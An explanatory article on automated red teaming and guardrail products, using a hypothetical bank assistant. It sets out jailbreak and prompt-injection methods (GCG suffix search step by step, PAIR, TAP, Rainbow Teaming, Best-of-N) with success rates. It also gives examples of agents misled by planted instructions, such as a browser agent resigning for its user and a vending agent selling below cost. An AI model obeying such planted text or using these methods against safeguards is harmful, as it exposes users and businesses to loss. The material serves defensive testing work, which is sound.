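# Automated jailbreak testing and guardrail products for deployed language models

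## Jailbreaks, guardrails and who controls each part of an application

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Companies now build these models into customer-service assistants, search tools and software that acts on a user's behalf. Developers train the models to decline some requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the training. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something that its developer, or the company deploying it, has forbidden.

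Vendors sell two services to address the problem. The first is automated red teaming, which some vendors call algorithmic red teaming. Software generates attacks, sends them to the model under test (the target model) and scores the replies. The second is the guardrail, a check outside the model's ordinary text generation that can block, alter or report an input, an output or an action. Vendors often combine the two with logging and policy management in a bundle called a security stack. The usual buyer is an application builder, a company that puts a language model, typically someone else's, into a product. How much a stack can do for that buyer depends on which parts of the application it reaches.

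### One request through a bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant that handles 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. The rest come from people who want to check their balance, dispute a charge or get help logging in. One customer writes that a shop charged her twice for the same purchase, and asks for one of the payments back.

The bank's software puts her message after the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that opens every conversation. The bank writes the whole system prompt, which might set a refund limit of £50 and forbid any discussion of other people's accounts.

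An input check may score a message before it reaches the model. In a purchased product, a guardrail classifier does the scoring. This is a model that labels text as allowed or forbidden, and the security vendor trains and updates it. The bank usually decides which categories to check and whether a flagged message is refused, transferred to a human or just logged.

The language model belongs to its developer, a company such as OpenAI or Google. The developer chose the training data and carried out the safety training, which makes the model more likely to refuse certain requests. The bank typically rents access to the model and doesn't see the training data or the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, as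 the networking company Cisco warns its customers.

To handle the refund, the model needs the bank's refund policy and the customer's recent transactions. The bank's software looks these up and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The bank chooses which sources to search, but it did not write everything in them. The shop supplied the description on the card payment, and the customer may have uploaded a receipt.

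The model may then produce a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a function, such as "issue refund", and gives an account and an amount. The model cannot move money itself. The bank's code receives the tool call and either runs the function or does not, so the bank decides whether a £5,000 refund can ever go out.

An output check can score the reply before the customer sees it. The vendor again supplies the classifier, and the bank supplies the settings. The last part is the log. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises builders to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can reveal the early attempts.

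Guardrail software can attach to most of these points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists five: user input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and their results, and output. Checks on input and output are the most common. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a check on retrieved documents can reject a passage or mask sensitive data in it. A configuration with no checks forwards requests to the model.

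So a builder can install a guardrail product and still leave retrieved documents and tool traffic unchecked. The software company Red Hat packages the same library, and its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a set-up in which the endpoint for ordinary chat requests checks the input and the output. Retrieved documents and tool traffic have a separate endpoint, and the bank's engineers have to write the code that sends the material there.

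### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

An attacker can get in through either the customer's message or the uploaded receipt. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types a message designed to get a forbidden result. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

Prompt injection uses instructions to override what an application's developer or user intended, and attackers often hide these instructions in material that the model reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may treat that text as an instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the system and the recruiter did nothing unusual.

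Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison recalls coining "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and treats jailbreaking as a separate issue. Willison (2024) had already complained about people who confuse the two. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a security non-profit that publishes a well-known list of risks in language-model applications, classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more useful for the bank, because a check on the customer's message does nothing about an instruction in her receipt.

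Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine treats the form's contents as data. David C argues that the comparison is misleading because it suggests that prompt injection will have a similar fix. A language model makes no internal distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the system prompt and the receipt.

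He concludes that builders should assume some injections will work and limit what follows. If a model can call a tool, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. He therefore favors fixed rules in ordinary code over filters for malicious text, and he warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. In the bank's case, a refund cap in the payment code holds even when the model has followed the wrong instruction, while a cap in the system prompt might not.

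### Safety training, guardrails and whose harm they prevent

Refusals from safety training and from a guardrail look much the same to a customer, but the bank can change only the guardrail. Safety training alters the model's weights, so it affects every application that uses the model. A guardrail is separate software that the bank can tune, replace or switch off without changing the model. The guardrail can also stop a reply that the model has already produced.

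The two also tend to address different harms. Developers worry a lot about harm to the public. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the sample goals for an automated red team are to elicit advice on stealing a car and building a bomb. If someone extracts bomb-making advice from the bank's assistant, the bank is briefly embarrassed, but the danger falls mainly on other people.

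The bank's own losses would come from more ordinary failures. The assistant might reveal one customer's balance to another, or refund a purchase that never happened. Safety training is of limited help here, because the model's developer does not know about the bank's £50 limit and a request for a £200 refund contains no offensive or dangerous language. A classifier for hate speech or weapons advice will let the request through for the same reason. Only the bank can decide which refunds to forbid, and someone has to turn that rule into a test, a guardrail setting or a line of code.

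### What an attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and it justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst-case adversary. Its white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimises against the particular defence in place.

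An ordinary customer of the bank has black-box access. A former employee who remembers the system prompt has somewhat more. If the bank had built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an outsider could practise attacks on an exact copy of the model, though without the bank's prompt or guardrail. The bank's own testers know the system prompt and every tool, but they usually have only black-box access to the developer's model and the vendor's classifier, the two components they most need to test.

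### Counting attacks and false alarms

Suppose the bank's guardrail flags 90 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless requests. The table applies these invented rates to one month of traffic.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1 per cent. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, here about 1.1 per cent.

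Harmless requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the flags concern an attack. If every flagged request is blocked, roughly eleven of every twelve blocked requests are harmless. Even if the vendor cut the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent, the bank would see 999 false alarms a month against 900 correctly flagged attacks.

Testers often report an attack success rate (ASR), which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. For example, a tester might try 20 wordings of each of 50 forbidden requests, for a total of 1,000 attempts. If 30 attempts succeed and they cover 15 of the requests, the ASR is 3 per cent of attempts but 30 per cent of requests. The share of requests matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

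The table does not give the attack success rate (ASR). Some of the 100 attacks that get past the guardrail may still fail, because the model may refuse or the bank's code may decline the refund.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the choice of test prompts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose ASR can mislead unless the prompts concern banking. According to the review, comparing the ASRs of two different applications can mislead even more. It adds that the ASR from a single session may not be reproducible, and suggests repeated runs to get a ballpark value. A bank that buys a test and receives one percentage should ask which prompts were used and how many times the test was run.

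### Where the paired product came from

The idea of selling tests and a protective layer together predates the current chatbots. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, and Kojin Oshiba, a machine-learning engineer, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019. Its product was an "AI Firewall", which the company's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* describes as software that learns from a specific model's weaknesses and wraps around the model to protect it from mistakes.

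When Robust Intelligence raised $30 million in December 2021, SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) described two of its tools. One ran hundreds of tests on a neural network before release. The other, the firewall, ran alongside the network in production and notified engineers of problems. The company's own announcement discussed models for fraud detection, lending and insurance, including a class of fraud models that gave entirely different results depending on whether a single field was in capitals. This happened because the data came from several sources in slightly different formats, not because anyone had attacked the models.

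Two months later Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which describes a way to automate the testing of chatbots. They used one language model, now known as the attacker model, to write questions. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answered them. A classifier acted as the judge, the component that decides whether an attack has succeeded, and scored each answer for offensiveness. Of the half a million questions, 18,444 drew offensive replies, an ASR of 3.7 per cent. Few of these were jailbreaks in any strong sense, since only about 2 per cent of the questions were offensive. The same questions produced 1,709 replies that repeated 13 or more consecutive words from the training data.

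Perez and colleagues used their test results to propose what were in effect guardrails: blocking phrases common in offensive replies, giving a canned response when a user asks for a quotation, and blocking phone numbers that are rare in the training data. They also acknowledged that the judge is the weak point. A judge with many false positives needs a human or another classifier to check what it flags, and one with many false negatives misses whole kinds of failure. A clean result is evidence only about the kinds of question tested.

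Robust Intelligence later applied its own pair of tools to language models, under the slogan "Protect what you test". The company said that AI Validation attacked a model automatically and AI Protection supplied guardrails configured for the weaknesses it found. Cisco, already an investor, announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence and had completed the purchase by 24 September, though it elsewhere gives the date as October. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) explains that the purchase appealed to Cisco because it could insert the checks into the networking and security products that already carry its customers' traffic. The technology became the core of Cisco AI Defense.

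Robust Intelligence also published a table comparing its coverage with an earlier edition of OWASP's list of ten risks. The company marked its guardrail "not applicable" for two of them, insecure plug-in design and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it should have). In the bank's assistant, those risks correspond to the refund function and its permissions, which the bank's own engineers are still responsible for.

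## How algorithms search for jailbreaks

Automated red-teaming tools treat finding a jailbreak as a search problem. After each round of attacks, the software keeps the prompts that scored best and uses them to write the next batch, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a customer could get its assistant to reveal someone else's balance. A human tester might try a few dozen wordings in an afternoon, while software can try thousands and build new prompts from the near misses.

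Search methods differ mainly in how they generate candidate prompts and what their scores measure. These choices largely determine how much access to the target model a tester needs and how many queries the search takes.

### Gradient search

A tester who has a model's weights can score a prompt without reading any reply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix, then changes the suffix one token at a time to make the model more likely to comply.

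The search needs a number to improve. A forbidden request has many possible answers, so aiming for one exact answer would be too narrow. Instead, GCG aims for an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that has begun that way usually carries on. If x is the prompt with its suffix and y is the chosen opening, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model starts its reply with y. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the loss is about 6.9. If it is 1 in 2, the loss is about 0.7. The opening has to restate the request because the search could otherwise settle on a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would then happily agree to something harmless.

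With 20 positions and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token. Testing all of them at every step would take far too long. GCG narrows the choice with the gradient, which estimates how much each possible swap would change the loss. One step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
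3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each one to get its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps. At 512 evaluations a step, that comes to 256,000 runs of the model for one search.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also used gradients, but it picked one position in advance and tested swaps only there. This restriction made it much less effective. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt got Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to produce 25 per cent of a set of exact harmful strings, while GCG got it to produce 88 per cent.

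GCG can also search for a universal jailbreak by adding up the losses for several forbidden requests and looking for one suffix that lowers the total. Zou and colleagues found that the search worked better when it started with one request and added the next only after the suffix had worked on all the earlier ones. They built suffixes on 25 requests and tried them on 100 new ones. A single suffix succeeded on 98 per cent of the new requests against Vicuna and 84 per cent against Meta's Llama 2.

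Neither the bank nor its customers have the weights needed to compute a gradient. They could run the search on an open-weight model and hope that the suffix also works on the bank's. In 2023 this often worked. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open-weight models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 forbidden requests. They counted a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, and reported an ASR of 87 per cent for GPT-3.5, 47 per cent for GPT-4 and 2 per cent for Claude 2. Transfer to other models improved over roughly the first half of the 500-step search and then declined, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the models used in the search.

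### Refinement by an attacker model

When a tester can only send prompts to the target model and read its replies, a second language model, the attacker, can write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker model receives a goal, such as obtaining another customer's balance, and instructions on how to persuade the target. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the software passes the prompt, the reply and the verdict back to the attacker model, which writes down what to improve and tries again. The attacker model sees the whole history, but the target gets each prompt in a new conversation.

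A tester can divide a limited number of queries into a few long conversations or many short ones. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came on the first or second query. When they let conversations run past 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They settled on 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds, which caps the search at 90 queries per forbidden request.

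On a set of 100 forbidden requests, PAIR succeeded on 88 per cent against Vicuna, 48 per cent against GPT-4, 4 per cent against Llama 2 and 0 per cent against Claude 2. These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest. With the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88 per cent of requests against Vicuna, compared with 69 per cent with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 was the larger model. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it worse at writing attacks.

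PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, which makes them harder to filter than GCG's suffixes. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter, which blocks very improbable text, can catch them. When Chao and colleagues replayed their attacks on Vicuna through such a filter, GCG's success rate fell from 56 to 3 per cent, while PAIR's fell from 88 to 81 per cent.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, saw two weaknesses in PAIR. Its separate conversations all begin from the same instructions, so many of them try nearly the same thing. The attacker model also tends to wander off the goal. Several members of the team worked at Robust Intelligence. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

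1. **Branch.** The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt.
2. **Filter.** An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for the same thing. In the bank's case, it would remove a prompt asking how a customer can check her own balance.
3. **Query and score.** The software sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator model scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
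4. **Prune.** The software keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round and deletes the rest.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes TAP as beam search, a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. In the tree below, the scores are made up, each prompt has two variations, and at most two prompts survive each round.

```
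Round 1   Goal
          ├── A     score 2    keep
          └── B     score 4    keep

Round 2   A
          ├── A1    off topic  delete without sending
          └── A2    score 3    delete
          B
          ├── B1    score 7    keep
          └── B2    score 5    keep

Round 3   B1
          ├── B1a   off topic  delete without sending
          └── B1b   score 10   jailbreak, stop
          B2
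          ├── B2a   not sent, search over
          └── B2b   not sent, search over
```

The target receives six prompts here: A, B, A2, B1, B2 and B1b. Without the filter or the early stop it would have received ten.

In their experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues used four variations per prompt, ten survivors and ten rounds. The first round can send at most 4 prompts. All of them can survive, so the second round can send 16. From the third round on, ten survivors produce 40 prompts a round. The most that TAP can send in ten rounds is therefore 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340. (The formula in the paper has one extra term and gives 380, and the looser bound beside it gives 400.)

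The reported average query counts are far lower. TAP sent GPT-4 a mean of 28.8 queries per forbidden request and succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests, according to the evaluator model. Most searches ended early because they succeeded. TAP sent Claude 3 Opus a mean of 116 queries and succeeded on 60 per cent of requests. It succeeded on only 4 per cent against Llama 2.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much each part of TAP contributed by removing one part at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84 per cent of requests with a mean of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48 per cent, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times to make up for its smaller size. Without the off-topic filter, success fell to 72 per cent and the mean number of queries more than doubled to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can score well enough to displace useful ones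 from the ten that the search keeps, and they tend to lead to more off-topic prompts.

TAP's prompts transferred to other models better than GCG's did. Of 49 TAP prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, while none of 50 GCG suffixes did.

### Evolutionary search for varied attacks

PAIR and TAP pursue one goal at a time and stop at the first success. If the bank fixes the weakness that B1b exposed, it still doesn't know whether an attack can get around its refund rules, or whether there are other ways to extract a balance. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search for a collection of different attacks.

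Rainbow Teaming fills a grid whose rows are ten categories of harm and whose columns are ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. In each iteration, the software takes a prompt from the grid and picks a different cell. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and then its style. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell then holds whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

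The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each on a fixed scale, because once a prompt scores 10 out of 10, a better one can't rank above it. Moving prompts between cells also helps, since an attack about fraud may need only small changes to work for cybercrime. The search did worse when the mutator had to start from scratch each time.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3, as judged by GPT-4. This ASR is a share of the 100 prompts that survived the search, so it isn't comparable with PAIR's, which is a share of forbidden requests. It also depends on a rule that discards any rewrite too similar to the original. Without that rule the rate rose to 99 per cent, but the grid filled with near copies of a few good attacks, so the higher score was less informative for a tester.

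The grid covers only the categories someone has put in it, and the published ones concern things like violence, self-harm and criminal planning. The bank could add its own, such as exposing a balance or exceeding the refund limit, but it would have to run the search against the model it uses. Samvelyan and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the prompts carried over from one model to another, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 about 1 per cent of the time.

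### Repeated sampling

The simplest search repeats the same request without adjusting it after a failure. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a request that fails 99 times may succeed on the hundredth.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

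1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 per cent and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 300 attempts it is 95 per cent. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times.

The formula assumes that the attempts differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, asking 100 times is no better than asking once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by counting the distinct replies. The formula also assumes that every request has the same p. If half of the forbidden requests succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts break only about 43 per cent of the requests, and no number of attempts will break more than half.

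*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that makes random changes to a request, such as switching letters between upper and lower case, and sends up to N versions. On 159 forbidden requests, a single unaltered attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.6 per cent. The ASR rose to 41 per cent with 100 altered versions and 78 per cent with 10,000. For GPT-4o, it reached 89 per cent with 10,000. The researchers checked every flagged reply by hand, since even an accurate judge will make some mistakes over that many attempts.

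The random changes help because they make the attempts more varied. At 500 attempts, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating the same request unchanged, depending on the model.

The results rose much more slowly than the formula with a single p would predict. For 100 attempts to break 41 per cent of requests, p would have to be about 0.5 per cent. A thousand attempts would then break more than 99 per cent. In fact, even 10,000 attempts broke only 78 per cent, because the easy requests gave way early and the hard ones remained. Hughes and colleagues described the pattern with a power law:

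−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half.

A tester could use the curve to save money by running 1,000 attempts and extrapolating to 10,000. When Hughes and colleagues did this, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, where underestimating matters most. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. It argues that the limited size of the datasets could explain other researchers' reports that success starts to climb faster once N is large enough. I wouldn't extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts a tester actually made.

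Any success rate should therefore be reported with its query budget. The table lists the largest query budget in each published set-up and what the researchers reported spending.

| Method | Access needed | Largest budget per forbidden request | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---:|---|
| GCG | Model weights | 256,000 | 1.8 hours on one specialised processor, per Chao and colleagues |
| Best-of-N | Ordinary queries | 10,000 | $9 for a test of GPT-4o with N = 100, per Hughes and colleagues |
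| TAP | Ordinary queries | 340 | Under $3 per request, per Mehrotra and colleagues |
| PAIR | Ordinary queries | 90 | 34 seconds and about $0.03 against Vicuna, per Chao and colleagues |

### Reinforcement learning

In PAIR and TAP, whatever the attacker model learns during a search is lost when the search ends. Reinforcement learning retains it through training. The attacker model writes an attack and receives a reward if it works, and training adjusts the model's weights so that similar attacks become more likely. This takes a lot of compute up front, but the trained model can then apply what it learned to new targets.

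If the reward depends only on success, the attacker model can keep earning it with one good trick, and this repetition is the typical failure. Researchers have tried adding a reward for novelty, which compares each attack with earlier ones. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), such rewards can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on.

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training an attacker model on varied goals. Before training, the researchers assemble a set of instructions, each with its own success criteria. During training, the model receives one of these instructions and earns a reward if the result meets the matching criteria, so an attack that works for one goal may earn no reward for another.

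By December 2025, OpenAI was training attackers against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that hides instructions in material such as emails. Before it commits to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses this record, which is much more informative than a pass or fail, to revise the draft and try again. Outside attackers don't get the same record because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning.

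In one attack this method found, a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company still thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

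OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a larger version of the same idea. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their assigned task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods to keep earning rewards. OpenAI said the training used about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

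OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, it reported one-sixth as many failures for GPT-5.6 Sol as for its best production model four months earlier. It also reported that 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 2,000 of them for a 63 per cent chance of success, compared with about 100 at a 1 per cent success rate.

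All of these figures are OpenAI's own measurements, and the 0.05 per cent comes from the same attacker that helped to train the model. A model may become very good at resisting one attacker without resisting others equally well. OpenAI tested the model on scenarios it had kept out of training, which partly addresses this concern, but attacks from an independent team would address more of it.

In the test most relevant to the bank, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders. The company Andon Labs had built the agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real one. GPT-Red got an expensive item marked down to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The bank worries about these kinds of business failures, but it can't run the same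 test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. The bank benefits only if the model it rents has been through that training.

### From findings to regression tests

A red-teaming pipeline can turn jailbreaks into regression tests, which software teams run automatically whenever someone changes the code to check that old faults have not come back. For each finding, the pipeline saves the prompt, the reply and the judge's verdict, along with the versions of the model, system prompt and guardrail. A person confirms that the failure is real and removes near duplicates. After the bank's engineers fix the problem, the attack joins the set that runs before every release.

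Hughes and colleagues found that a successful best-of-N prompt worked only about 20 per cent of the time when they resent it. If the bank runs such a prompt once, the test has about an 80 per cent chance of passing by luck, even if nobody has fixed anything. Ten runs bring that chance down to about 11 per cent, and 20 runs to about 1 per cent. The set also needs harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as ordinary questions about refunds, because otherwise a change that makes the assistant refuse every refund will look like a perfect fix.

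A model that passes the old tests can still be vulnerable to new attacks, as Samvelyan and colleagues showed with Llama 2. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times to collect 1,500 prompts, fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,200 of them, and tested it on the other 300. The ASR fell from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent. When they ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, 39 per cent of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. The training had helped, but a team that tested only the saved prompts would have thought the problem was almost gone. The bank needs to repeat the search as well as the tests, especially after its supplier changes the model.

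### Agents that run the whole test

Somebody still has to choose the attacks, write the code that connects them to the target, and sort the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes over most of this work. All three work at Dreadnode, the security company that makes the agent. The user describes a goal in plain language. The agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods, including TAP, writes the code, runs it and produces a report. A command-line version can run inside a company's automated release checks.

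In Dreadnode's case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 goals. It ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 attempts, in about three hours, and the user wrote no code. Dreadnode claims that doing this work manually takes weeks.

The headline attack success rate of 85 per cent matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, and the findings include low-severity ones. By the study's count, 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) were full jailbreaks, 20 were partial and 253 ended in refusal. Full and partial jailbreaks total 421, so at least 152 findings must have come from attacks that the model refused. The same language model served as both attacker and judge. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overstate severity, and their product lets a person reclassify any finding and then recalculates the totals.

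The agent removed the need for programming, but the 68 goals came from Dreadnode's own datasets on harmful content and bias. The target was a bare model with no refund function or customer records. To test its assistant, the bank would have to write goals about balances and refunds and connect the agent to a test copy of the application, where a successful attack moves no real money.

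## How guardrail classifiers are built

A guardrail classifier has to catch new attacks as well as the ones that red teaming has already found. Most classifiers do this by giving each message a score. In *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail blocks a message if its score s is above a threshold τ, and otherwise forwards it to the target model. Designs differ in what they use to compute the score and how much computation this takes.

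### Pattern rules and small detectors

The simplest guardrail is a pattern rule, which matches fixed strings or formats, such as a six-digit sort code followed by an eight-digit account number. It takes very little compute, and an engineer can see exactly why it blocked something. Pattern rules are good at keeping account numbers out of replies but bad at judging what someone wants. A rule that blocks the phrase "another customer's balance" misses the same request in Welsh, and it also blocks a customer complaining that the app showed her another customer's balance.

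A small fine-tuned detector learns from examples instead. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, is a language model that outputs a label instead of text. Meta trained it to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a plainly worded request for something harmful may get through. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists an F1 score of only 8.5 out of 100 for the larger version on AEGIS2.0, a dataset whose labels mark harmful content. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score is probably low because the test doesn't match the detector's purpose.

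### Language models as classifiers

Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a larger language model that reads a prompt or a reply and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 comes in versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models this large can use more context than a small detector, but they need far more computation for each message.

Developers train guardrail classifiers on prompts already labeled for safety, and the choice of labels greatly affects performance. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of three public datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 82 on that dataset's test set, while the other two versions scored 72 and 68. All three datasets cover general harms such as toxic language, not a company's own rules.

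Before classifying a prompt, the resulting guardrail, ARBITER, writes out the most plausible innocent reading and then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. This should help with ambiguous messages, such as a customer asking how to get into her late mother's account. But the safety label takes up only a token or so in an answer that may run to hundreds. Ordinary training averages the error over all the tokens, so a wrong label would barely change the average. Islam and colleagues therefore averaged the error separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts, then added these averages using weights they chose.

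Written reasoning is slow because the model generates it one token at a time. The same team's later guardrail, LR-GUARD, replaces the written reasoning with 32 learned tokens that the model processes in a single pass. Islam and colleagues report that it ran 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER when handling one request at a time, with broadly similar accuracy. LR-GUARD can still write an explanation on request, but it does so after making the decision, so the explanation may not be the actual reason a message was blocked.

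### Policies in plain language

Changing the rules for the classifiers above usually requires more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, instead takes a written policy along with the message and judges whether the message breaks it. The bank could add a sentence forbidding refunds to a new account and see the effect on the next request. The drawback is that the classifier has to read the policy and reason about it for every message.

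SelfGrader also takes its rules from a prompt, but it generates no reasoning. It prompts a language model to grade a message's harmfulness from 0 to 9 and uses the probability the model assigns to each digit. A generated answer would discard this information, since the model would answer "safe" whether it assigned that answer a probability of 51 or 99 per cent.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to 5, 0.5 to 6 and 0.3 to 7. The harmfulness score is the weighted average, 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1. SelfGrader then asks a second question, how harmless the message is, and combines the two answers:

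s = ½ × harmfulness + ½ × (9 − harmlessness)

If the harmlessness score is 1.9, the combined score is 6.6. The prompt also includes graded example messages so that a 6 has a consistent meaning. A bank would have to write its own graded examples, and the method works only with a model that exposes its token probabilities.

### Probes on the target model's activations

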